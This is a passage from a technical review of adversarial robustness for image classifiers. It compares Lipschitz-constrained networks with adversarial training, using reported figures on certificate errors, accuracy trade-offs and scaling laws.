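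A second experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct it. Kuang and colleagues required each network to be 1-Lipschitz in a norm learned during training. Their networks reconstructed the training images with 12–24% less error than principal component analysis, the best linear method. The other Lipschitz-constrained networks, including ones with MaxMin, did about as well as the linear method or worse.

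### What can make a certificate false

A certificate is false if the software underestimates the Lipschitz constant. Power iteration does this whenever it stops early, because it measures the stretch of a single vector, which cannot exceed the spectral norm. If the starting vector is perpendicular to the direction of greatest stretch, the method may never find that direction.

Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues proposed in 2023, approaches the norm from above. Starting from M₀ = M, it computes

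Mᵢ₊₁ = MᵢᵀMᵢ,

which squares every singular value. It then takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries of Mₙ, known as the Frobenius norm. This equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never below the largest one. Taking the 2ⁿ-th root gives an upper bound on the spectral norm of M. Repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the sum, so the bound quickly becomes tight.

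The table compares the methods on a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.9. Power iteration starts halfway between the two corresponding directions.

| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.951 | 1.345 |
| 1 | 0.962 | 1.134 |
| 2 | 0.971 | 1.046 |
| 3 | 0.979 | 1.011 |
| 4 | 0.985 | 1.001 |

After four rounds, power iteration's estimate is 1.5% too low. The same error in each of ten layers would make the network's bound 14% too low and its certified radii 16% too large. Gram iteration would make the radii about 1% too small, so they would still be valid. It takes more computation per round because it multiplies whole matrices, but it only needs to be run once, after training.

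Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found more serious errors in the published certifier for GloRo networks. After each round, power iteration divides its vector by the vector's length to rescale it to length 1. The GloRo code added 10⁻⁹ to the length to avoid dividing by zero. For layers with very small weights, 10⁻⁹ is larger than the length itself, so the vector shrinks from round to round and the estimated norm is too low.

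Tobler and colleagues exploited the flaw using an ordinary MNIST network with an accuracy of 98.45%. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the network's scores essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at an l2 radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the test images it had certified. Anyone could publish such a network with a false claim of robustness, and users who checked it with the same certifier would confirm the claim.

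A second bug made the certifier approve, at every radius, any input whose output scores were all equal, although such an input lies on a decision boundary. A third error came from floating-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with limited precision and range. With weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the computed Lipschitz constant was exactly zero, so every prediction appeared stable at any distance.

Tobler and colleagues then wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose software checks proofs that a program meets its specification. The certifier uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, and it tracks the error whenever it rounds a number. The proof assumes a few standard mathematical facts, such as that the Frobenius norm is never below the spectral norm.

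The verified certifier was almost as tight as the unverified code. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 128 units, it certified 95.74% of predictions at radius 0.3, and the unverified code certified 95.76%. Attacks failed on 97.46%, so at most 1.72% of the predictions were robust but uncertified. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes on a laptop, after which each prediction took about 8 milliseconds to certify. For a CIFAR-10 network with 1,536 hidden units, computing the bounds took 19 hours. That network's certified robust accuracy at radius 0.141 was 35.95%, 0.22 points below the unverified figure, but its clean accuracy was only 57.7%.

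The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. Its proof also treats the network's scores as exact, but a network in use computes them in floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could still produce a false certificate when a margin is barely wide enough.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing obtains a Lipschitz bound for any classifier without examining its layers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and predicts the class with the most votes. A small change to the input changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so each class's share of the votes changes gradually even where the original classifier switches abruptly. The slope of this share is at most 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ. At σ = 0.25 the maximum slope is 1.6, so a class with 90% of the votes keeps its majority within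 an l2 distance of (0.9 − 0.5) / 1.6 = 0.25. The true share is an average over infinitely many noisy copies, which software can only estimate from a sample. As Brau and colleagues explain, the guarantee therefore holds only with a chosen probability, and greater confidence requires more computation for each prediction.

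## What the two methods do to measured sensitivity

Adversarial training lowers the slopes that a search finds near images, while a Lipschitz constraint limits the slope at every input. Most studies measure only one of these quantities, and after adversarial training one can rise while the other falls.

### Local slopes after adversarial training

Yang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods and measured their accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack with changes of up to 0.031. They also measured the slope near the data by searching around each test image for the largest ratio of output change to input change, then averaging the results.

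| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Average local slope | Slope × 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8 | 0.0 | 425.7 | 13.2 |
| Local linearity penalty | 91.4 | 22.1 | 94.7 | 2.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7 | 21.3 | 28.5 | 0.88 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5 | 43.5 | 26.2 | 0.81 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 85.0 | 43.7 | 28.0 | 0.87 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.6 | 46.6 | 22.4 | 0.70 |
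| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5 | 48.6 | 13.1 | 0.40 |

Adversarial training reduced the average slope 16-fold, and TRADES with β = 6 reduced it 33-fold. Both methods also reduced it on other datasets. On SVHN, the slope was 149.8 after ordinary training, 16.5 after adversarial training and 5.2 after TRADES with β = 6. On a subset of ImageNet, the three values were about 32,200, 288 and 201.

These reductions depend on the attack used in training. Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, tracked the error of the linear approximation to the loss while training CIFAR-10 networks. The error jumped when catastrophic overfitting occurred in training with single-step FGSM examples, but it stayed negligible throughout training with TRADES, which used ten attack steps.

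Penalizing this error kept single-step training stable. The best version reached 50.9% accuracy under PGD, compared with 49.0% for TRADES, but under AutoAttack, a stronger test, it scored 45.8%, compared with 46.4% for TRADES.

### Why similar slopes can go with different robustness

The network trained with the gradient penalty and the one trained with TRADES at β = 1 had almost the same average slope, but the TRADES network was twice as accurate under attack. Slope alone cannot explain the difference in accuracy, because robustness also depends on the margin.

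The last column of the table shows how large a class's lead must be to withstand any change within the budget. The measured ratio uses the sum of the absolute changes in all the outputs, which is at least as large as the change in one class's lead over another. Multiplying the ratio by the budget therefore gives the furthest the lead can fall, if the search found the steepest ratio. At an average slope of 28, a lead of 1.0 survives every change within the budget, but a lead of 0.5 may not.

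Rescaling alone can also produce an average slope close to that of the adversarially trained network. Dividing every output of the ordinary network by 16 would lower its average slope to 26.6 without making it any more robust.

The gradient penalty probably narrowed the margins as well as flattening the outputs. The network trained with it classified 94.9% of its training images correctly, while the adversarially trained and TRADES networks in the table reached about 99% or more. The average may also hide a few images near which the output changes very steeply, and the ten-step search may have missed the steepest ratios. Telling these explanations apart would require the margins and slopes of individual images.

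On the ImageNet subset, the gradient penalty gave a much lower average slope than TRADES with β = 1 (887 versus 2,145), but also lower accuracy under attack (62.1% versus 79.9%). A higher slope also accompanied higher accuracy under attack among networks trained by related methods on CIFAR-10. Robust self-training minimizes a weighted sum of the losses on clean and attacked images. Raising the weight on attacked images from 0.5 to 2 increased accuracy under PGD from 39.6% to 41.8%, but also increased the slope from 20.7 to 23.8.

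Flattening a network too much can also lower its accuracy, both on clean inputs and under attack. For the smaller of two MNIST networks, raising β in TRADES from 3 to 6 cut the average slope from 7.8 to 2.9, but clean accuracy fell from 99.0% to 97.5% and accuracy under attack from 96.7% to 93.7%. In these experiments, large differences in slope, such as 426 versus 26, go with large differences in robustness, but small differences do not predict which of two networks is more robust.

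### Wider networks have steeper losses

Researchers often use wide networks for adversarial training because they are more accurate. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, found that width also makes predictions less stable. They trained 34-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES at three widths, the widest with ten times as many channels as the narrowest. They measured local slope as the largest l1 norm of the loss gradient among the ten steps of each training attack. Wider networks generally had steeper losses near the training images.

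They also measured the share of test images whose predicted class did not change under PGD, whether or not the prediction was correct. The table gives percentages for two values of β.

| Width | β | Clean accuracy | Stable predictions | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3 | 69.3 | 47.8 |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4 | 68.3 | 54.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9 | 67.3 | 54.2 |
| 1 | 18 | 70.1 | 74.6 | 47.0 |
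| 5 | 18 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 55.4 |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2 | 72.0 | 56.4 |

At β = 6, increasing the width from 5 to 10 slightly improved clean accuracy but not accuracy under attack, because fewer predictions were stable. A larger β made up for this. The best value tested was 9 for the narrowest network, 12 for the middle one and 18 for the widest. Earlier work had tuned β on small networks and reused it on wide ones, which made wide networks look less robust than they could be.

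Wu and colleagues support the measurement with a theorem about fully connected networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. In these networks, the gradient norm of the loss near an image is at most of order √(mH), where m is the width and H is the depth. Making the network ten times wider raises this limit by a factor of about 3.2. The measurements are stronger evidence that the gradient norm grows with width, because the limit can rise without the norm rising.

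Khromov and Singh found the opposite trend in ordinary convolutional networks, whose steepest sampled slopes fell once the networks were wide enough to fit the training data easily. Both results can be right, because Khromov and Singh measured the slope of the scores at the same images for networks trained without attacks, while Wu and colleagues measured the slope of the loss, which also depends on the network's confidence.

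### The bound over all inputs can rise

Adversarial training controls the network only around training images, so the slope can grow elsewhere. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) tracked an estimated upper bound on the global Lipschitz constant of a ResNet-18 during PGD training on CIFAR-10. They ranked the training images by their loss under attack, averaged over all of training, then trained separate networks on the 10,000 easiest, 10,000 random and 10,000 hardest images.

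The bound rose during training in all three cases, and it rose much faster on the hardest images. The table gives the bound's value for three l-infinity budgets.

| Training images | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 10,000 | 59,100 | 60,600 | 145,400 |
| Random 10,000 | 289,800 | 799,600 | 936,300 |
| Hardest 10,000 | 724,200 | 1,176,000 | 5,672,400 |

At the usual budget of 8/255, the hardest images led to a bound 39 times as high as the easiest did. With l2 budgets from 0.5 to 1.0, the bound was about 30,000 to 37,000 for the easiest images and 600,000 to 800,000 for the hardest.

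An example shows why hard images and large budgets can make a network steeper. Suppose two images with different labels are an l2 distance of 1 apart, and the network must output +1 for one and −1 for the other. The output must change by 2 over a distance of 1, so the slope must reach at least 2 somewhere between the images. If the network must also keep its output constant within 0.25 of each image, only half the distance is left for the change, and the slope must reach at least 4. Harder images are often ambiguous or mislabelled, so they can lie close to images of another class.

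Liu and colleagues prove a related result for networks with outputs between −1 and 1. Under assumptions about the data, the Lipschitz constant must exceed a limit that rises with the noise in the labels, the size of the budget and how closely the network fits the attacked training images. This agrees with the growth in the constant they measured late in training, when the network was fitting the hardest images and its accuracy on attacked test images was falling.

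The measured upper bound is weaker evidence than the theorem. It can grow while the true Lipschitz constant stays the same, and larger output scores raise it without making the network less robust. All the networks in the table were trained adversarially, so the figures do not show whether ordinary training would have given a smaller upper bound.

This is consistent with the falling slopes that Yang and colleagues measured. Adversarial training flattens a network only near the data, as Roth and colleagues found, whereas a global bound must also hold for inputs between the images.

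### Adding a Lipschitz penalty to adversarial training

A penalty on the layers can restrain the global bound while attacks flatten the network near the data. Araujo, Negrevergne and colleagues (2021), in *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory*, combined the two in one loss. Their penalty uses a bound on each convolution that is quick to compute. A convolution scales each wave in an image by a factor that depends on the wave's frequency ω. If fᵢⱼ(ω) is the factor between input channel i and output channel j, the spectral norm of the layer is at most

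√( Σⱼ max over ω of Σᵢ |fᵢⱼ(ω)|² ).

For a 3 × 3 kernel, they evaluate the factors on a grid of 10 × 10 frequencies. The true maximum is at most 1.25 times the largest value on this grid. On kernels from a trained network, the calculation took about half a millisecond and was within 2% of the exact norm on average. The result was often slightly too low, which does little harm in a penalty but would make a certificate unsafe.

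The loss sums the logarithms of these layer bounds, which is the same as penalizing the logarithm of their product. Araujo and colleagues trained a large residual network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD and an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The table gives percent accuracy under a stronger PGD attack with the same budget and under a Carlini–Wagner attack with two l2 budgets.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | l2, 0.6 | l2, 0.8 |
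|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 86.4 | 42.6 | 47.7 | 33.4 |
| Adversarial with Lipschitz penalty | 80.8 | 45.7 | 54.7 | 43.8 |

The penalty raised accuracy by 3 points under the l-infinity attack and by 10 points at the larger l2 budget, but lowered clean accuracy by almost 6 points. The larger gain under l2 makes sense because the penalty limits slopes in the l2 norm, while the training attacks use l-infinity. On ImageNet, a weaker penalty raised clean accuracy from 50.9% to 51.9% and accuracy at an l2 budget of 2 from 16.8% to 20.4%.

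Araujo and colleagues also measured the network's slope near the data, using Jacobian norms at the CIFAR-10 test images. Their penalty applied to separate layers, but it made the norms of the whole network more concentrated. Combining it with adversarial training strengthened the effect. Roth and colleagues had found almost no such effect from a penalty on the weight matrices alone, so the result may depend on the strength of the penalty or the architecture. Both penalties were soft, and neither experiment produced a certified bound.

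### A constrained network around one image

A hard Lipschitz constraint bounds sensitivity over all inputs by design, so it is more useful to compare how far an input must move before the prediction changes. In a CIFAR-10 example from Brau and colleagues, the ordinary ResNet-56's prediction changed within a distance of about 0.07, while the 1-Lipschitz network's prediction was certified not to change within about 0.24. They plotted both networks' margins on a plane through the image, with one axis along the direction in which the margin falls fastest at the image and the other along a random perpendicular direction.

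The constrained network's margin of 0.34 could fall by at most √2 × 0.07, or about 0.10, over the distance that eliminated the ResNet's lead.

The distance of 0.07 for the ResNet was found by searching a single plane, so its nearest adversarial example may be even closer. The 0.24 for the 1-Lipschitz network is a proven minimum across all directions, and its nearest adversarial example may be further away. The comparison uses only one image, so it does not establish how often the constrained network is the more robust of the two. It also does not include an adversarially trained network.

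### Both methods under the same attacks

Few studies measure adversarially trained and Lipschitz-constrained networks in the same way. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) does so for object detection, in which a network draws a box around each object and names its class. It replaces the convolutions in SSD, a common detector, with nearly orthogonal ones, but leaves the layers that predict the boxes unconstrained. A second version, SLipSSD, rescales the layers, which improves performance on clean images but raises the Lipschitz constant.

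Adversarial training used images altered by PGD attacks on either the class predictions or the boxes, with an l2 budget of 1. All the detectors were then tested on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with 20 classes of object, at a budget of 5. Spread evenly over a 300 × 300 colour image, that budget changes each colour value by about 2.5 on a scale of 0 to 255. The scores are mean average precision in percent, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and makes fewer false detections.

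| Attack | SSD | SLipSSD | SSD, adversarial training | SLipSSD, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 65.1 | 64.1 | 61.2 |
| PGD on classes | 0.8 | 2.7 | 16.8 | 13.2 |
| PGD on boxes | 1.7 | 7.2 | 33.3 | 31.9 |
| DAG | 0.0 | 0.7 | 15.1 | 20.3 |
| Adding false objects | 0.7 | 8.3 | 32.6 | 36.2 |
| Hiding objects | 0.9 | 7.3 | 33.1 | 34.7 |
| Changing labels | 0.5 | 13.6 | 38.4 | 53.7 |

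Adversarial training and the Lipschitz constraint gave similar clean scores, 64.1% and 65.1%, but adversarial training scored much higher under all six attacks. Combining the methods gave the best results on the four attacks not used in training, including a 15-point gain on the attack that changes labels. On the two PGD attacks, the combination did slightly worse than adversarial training alone. Adversarial training, which targets specific attacks, and the constraint, which limits slopes in general, therefore seem to complement each other.

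The comparison uses SLipSSD, the looser of the two constrained detectors. The stricter one, LipSSD, had a lower clean score (56.6%) but did better than SLipSSD under every attack at a budget of 3. It scored 16.6% and 33.2% under the PGD attacks on classes and boxes, respectively. The adversarially trained SSD matched those two scores at the larger budget of 5, so it would probably beat LipSSD on both attacks at equal budgets. Because the budgets differ, the results don't show which of the two would do better under the other attacks.

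The constraint preserved more of the clean performance on KITTI, a dataset of street scenes with three classes. Under the attack on boxes, LipSSD's score fell from 76.8% on clean images to 70.4% at a budget of 1 and 48.9% at a budget of 3, while the ordinary SSD's score fell from 79.8% to 27.5% and then 7.0%. These figures measure how quickly detection fails as the budget grows, not the slope of the network. Lébé and colleagues issue no certificates.

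### Which directions become less sensitive

A network with a lower average slope may still be more sensitive to some kinds of change than to others, depending partly on the norm used in training. *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices* (Araujo, 2021) compared the adversarial examples that a Carlini–Wagner attack found before and after adversarial training with an l-infinity budget of 0.3. Most of the examples moved from inside the l-infinity ball to outside it but stayed at the same l2 distance from the original image.

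Changing 100 pixels by 0.2 each and changing 16 pixels by 0.5 each both produce an l2 distance of 2, but only the first change fits the l-infinity budget. A network trained within that budget can become insensitive to the first kind of change and still be fooled by the second. This does not always happen. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Araujo and colleagues, l-infinity training also raised accuracy at an l2 budget of 0.6 from 0.2% to 47.7%.

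Sensitivity also varies with spatial frequency. Fine-grained noise is largely high-frequency, while fog and changes in contrast are mainly low-frequency. In a 2019 Fourier analysis, Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training made image classifiers more robust to high-frequency corruptions and less robust to low-frequency ones. An l2 Lipschitz constraint sets the same upper limit on sensitivity at every frequency, although the network's actual sensitivity may still vary.

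Example images suggest a similar change in LipSSD. When an attack made the ordinary SSD detect objects that were not there, the changes to the image looked mostly unstructured. Successful changes against LipSSD tended to follow shapes that resembled cars or runways. Lébé and colleagues present these images as illustrations and do not measure how common the pattern is.

Some insensitivity is harmful, because a change with a small l2 norm can alter what an image shows. Suppose erasing a stroke of nine fully bright pixels turns a handwritten 7 into a 1. The l2 norm of that change is √9 = 3. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 on all 784 pixels has a typical l2 norm of 0.2 × √784 = 5.6, but the digit remains readable. A network that predicts 7 for every image within an l2 distance of 5.6 from the original will also classify the altered digit as a 7.

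In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues made small changes to images that altered the images' class according to human labellers but not the predictions of adversarially trained and certified networks. Training against ordinary adversarial examples, which change a network's prediction but not the image's true class, made networks more prone to this error.

Stable predictions can also be wrong. In the narrowest network that Wu and colleagues tested, raising β from 6 to 18 increased the share of images with stable predictions from 69.3% to 74.6%, but the share with stable and correct predictions fell from 47.8% to 47.0%. The share with stable but wrong predictions therefore rose from 21.5% to 27.6%.

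## How much accuracy the two methods cost

Networks trained to resist input changes usually make more mistakes on unperturbed images than ordinary networks do. The size of the gap depends on which ordinary network they are compared with, and papers on adversarial training seldom include such a comparison. *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, compares 186 models on the RobustBench leaderboard with several baselines.

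### Adversarial training against ordinary training

The table gives averages for the robust models in percent, followed by how many percentage points their clean accuracy falls below each of three references. Two are the highest and the median clean accuracy among the ordinary models listed for each dataset on Papers with Code, a site that collects published results. The third is the accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture as the robust one.

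| Dataset and budget | Models | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

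The gap to the best model is the accuracy a user gives up by choosing a robust network over the most accurate one available. It includes the effects of differences unrelated to adversarial training. For example, CoCa, which has the best ImageNet score (91.0%), was pretrained on a huge collection of images and text. The gap to the same architecture trained without adversarial training is a better estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself. On CIFAR-10 with the l-infinity budget, this second gap is 4.4 points smaller, so more than a third of the gap to the best model comes from other differences.

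Comparing each robust model with the best ordinary model of its own time changes the average accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 only slightly, to 11.9 points, because ordinary models had already reached 99.5% accuracy by 2020.

The architecture matches are often approximate. For 94 models, *VanillaBench* found no published accuracy for an ordinary network of the same design, so it used a related one. For example, it used the smaller WideResNet-40-8 in place of WideResNet-70-16, which has 70 layers and 16 times the standard width. With exact matches only, the average gap is 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 with the l-infinity budget, 4.0 on CIFAR-10 with the l2 budget and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. All the ImageNet matches are exact, but some of the accuracies for ordinary networks come from an older training recipe, and a newer one would widen the gap.

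The CIFAR-100 figure of 17.5 points is probably too high. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has a clean accuracy of 75.1% and a reported gap of 20.2 points, which implies that the ordinary model used as a stand-in baseline scores 95.3%. That is the baseline's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches 80.8% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap about 6 points.

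### The most robust models

Averages over all the models include many early ones. The ten most robust models on CIFAR-10 with the l-infinity budget average 93.7% clean accuracy, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model. The gap is 13.1 points on ImageNet and 21.2 on CIFAR-100.

The leading CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and an accuracy of 75.3% under AutoAttack. It is a WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse, which modifies a network after training. MeanSparse models also lead the other three rankings, including CIFAR-10 at an l2 budget of 0.5 (95.5% clean, 87.3% under attack) and ImageNet (78.8% clean, 62.1% under attack). Among the CIFAR-10 models ranked at 8/255, MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, comes closest to the clean accuracy of the best ordinary model, at 4.3 points below it.

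The newest of the 186 models dates from 2024, and later work has not clearly surpassed the best of them. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues still gave about 74% as the best empirical robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly below the MeanSparse result. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) reports improving several leading models by adding a classifier that compares an image's features with a typical example of each class. This classifier can switch abruptly between examples, which makes standard gradient attacks unreliable. The paper therefore uses a specially designed attack, so its results are not directly comparable with those on the leaderboard.

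### Clean and certified accuracy of Lipschitz-bounded networks

The LipNeXt models of Hu and colleagues have the highest certified accuracies among Lipschitz-bounded networks. The table compares them with two earlier designs on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give certified robust accuracy in percent at three l2 radii.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
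|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The highest clean accuracy for a Lipschitz-constrained model is 92.7%, which is 6.8 percentage points below the best ordinary model and less than one point below the leading adversarially trained model.

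Designers of Lipschitz-constrained networks can give up some clean accuracy to classify more images correctly with a wide margin. The AOL network's clean accuracy is 13.4 points lower than that of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt trained without generated images, but its certified accuracy at 108/255 is 5.7 points higher. Part of the difference may come from the architecture, although Béthune and colleagues found the same trade-off when they changed only the temperature of the loss.

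Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, built an architecture that reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy at 36/255, depending on the training loss. Ordinary networks of similar size have a clean accuracy close to 93.2%, so most of the drop in clean accuracy comes from training for wide margins.

Networks lose much more accuracy on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for a radius of 36/255 and a radius of 1, about seven times as large.

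| Network | Parameters | Target radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet with generated images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 1 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

Training for the larger radius lowered the clean accuracy of the two-billion-parameter network by 16 points. Even the network trained for the smaller radius is 25.6 points below the median ordinary model in *VanillaBench*, while the leading adversarially trained model is 3.8 points below it.

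Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt improves certified accuracy at 36/255 by about 3 points over earlier work. It improves on BRONet with generated images by only half a point, although it has 23 times as many parameters. LipNeXt used no generated images on ImageNet, so adding them might raise its accuracy further.

### Why the two sets of figures do not give a ranking

On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 81.7% and the leading adversarially trained model has an accuracy of 75.3% under AutoAttack, but the two figures are for very different perturbation sizes. The certificate covers changes of up to 0.14 in l2 distance, while an attack with the l-infinity budget of 8/255 can move an image by up to 1.74 in l2 distance.

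The l2 results allow a closer comparison because they use the same norm and similar distances. The leading adversarially trained network has 87.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at a distance of 0.5, while the best LipNeXt network has 55.8% certified accuracy at 108/255, or about 0.42. Adversarial training is now ahead by more than 31 points.

That difference still reflects both robustness and how it was measured, because the 87.3% is an upper estimate and the 55.8% is a guaranteed minimum. In the temperature experiment by Béthune and colleagues, accuracy under attack at 108/255 exceeded certified accuracy by 5 to 37 points for the same network. LipNeXt could therefore be much more robust than its certificates prove. Running AutoAttack on it at a distance of 0.5 would give a fairer comparison.

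The leading l2 model has about 267 million parameters, roughly half as many as the best CIFAR-10 LipNeXt, and the two were trained on different data. Even comparing them under identical attacks would therefore not isolate the effect of the training method.

### What more data buys

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers now add millions of images from generative models. Without these generated images, enlarging LipNeXt beyond 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting. Adding them when training the 256-million-parameter network raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points. Certified accuracy rose by 6.0 points at a radius of 36/255 and by 11.6 points at 108/255, the hardest radius to certify.

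Prach and Lampert measured the effect of dataset size by training 1-Lipschitz networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10. To keep the amount of computation constant, they made proportionally more passes through the smaller subsets. Each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points to certified accuracy at 36/255. At that rate, raising certified accuracy from 60% to 80% would take four doublings, or 16 times as much data.

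The gains cannot continue at that rate indefinitely. Results on MNIST and CIFAR-100 suggest an S-shaped curve, with small gains when data is very scarce, steady gains per doubling of the data in the middle, and smaller gains again as accuracy approaches 100%. Increasing computation alone helped much less than adding data, and its benefit levelled off.

A lack of capacity does not explain these results. Prach and Lampert trained a fully connected 1-Lipschitz network without data augmentation, and it reached nearly 100% certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images at a radius of 1. It was therefore large enough to fit the training images robustly, but its certified accuracy on test images was far lower. Larger networks may still be necessary once there is much more data.

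More training data also appears to help ordinary networks withstand visible changes to images, though less than larger model size does. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They attacked the models with changes such as geometric masks, image corruptions and artistic styles, with no limit on the size of the change. The attacks' success rate was about 3.2 points lower with ten times as much training data, and about 13.4 points lower with ten times as many parameters.

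Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so the raw trend with the amount of data partly reflects model size. Data quality also mattered. DINOv2, trained on a carefully selected collection, was slightly more robust than SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images. These attacks did not use the networks' gradients to find the worst change, so the results are weak evidence of accuracy under AutoAttack.

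### Scaling laws for adversarial training

The record for accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% in six years, according to Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. The best models were often very large ones trained by industrial laboratories. To find out how far more computation could take this progress, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images. They fitted the test loss to the formula

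loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. Bartoldson and colleagues also let B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones, because better images lowered the loss.

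One study found that training a WideResNet with a ten-step attack takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the size of the network and D is the size of the dataset. A fixed amount of computation can therefore be used for a larger network or more images. With good generated images, the loss is lowest when both grow at nearly the same rate, so with ten times as much computation, the network and the dataset should each be about three times as large.

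The previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters and 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, was too large for its training data. With the same training computation, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.6% by training a network of 79 million parameters on more images. They then trained a WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million samples, using 300 million different generated images, and reached 73.7% under AutoAttack and 93.7% on clean images. This model is the source of the figure of about 74% that Brau and colleagues cite.

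A network trained only on generated images also beat the previous record, with 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.3% on clean images.

### The plateau near 90%

The fitted formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off at about 90%, even with perfect generated images and unlimited computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that approaching this level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 700 million times the computation used for their best model. Running that many operations would take 25,000 H100 processors around 3,000 years.

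The estimate extrapolates more than nine orders of magnitude beyond the data, since the largest training run behind the fit used about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations by the formula above. It also assumes current training methods and WideResNet architectures. More efficient methods could reduce the computation, as the smaller record-breaking network already did. The estimate is good evidence that scaling up current methods is impractical, but the exact power of ten is uncertain.

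Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether the plateau reflects a limit of the test itself by having three team members label the 2,629 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. The three averaged about 64% correct. If people could correctly label all 7,371 images that the model got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau.

Some attacked images no longer showed their original class clearly. Bartoldson and colleagues had people and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, label them. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images, and in 39% of those, the classifier and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Excluding the invalid images raises the classifier's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

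The close match between people and the plateau may be partly a coincidence, because three researchers are a small sample and the attack was designed to fool the network, not them. Still, the researchers made more mistakes on the attacked images than on the originals, which supports the conclusion that an l-infinity budget of 8/255 can obscure what a small image shows. To score 100% on this test, a network would therefore have to give the original label to some images that people no longer recognize.

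### The cost of training

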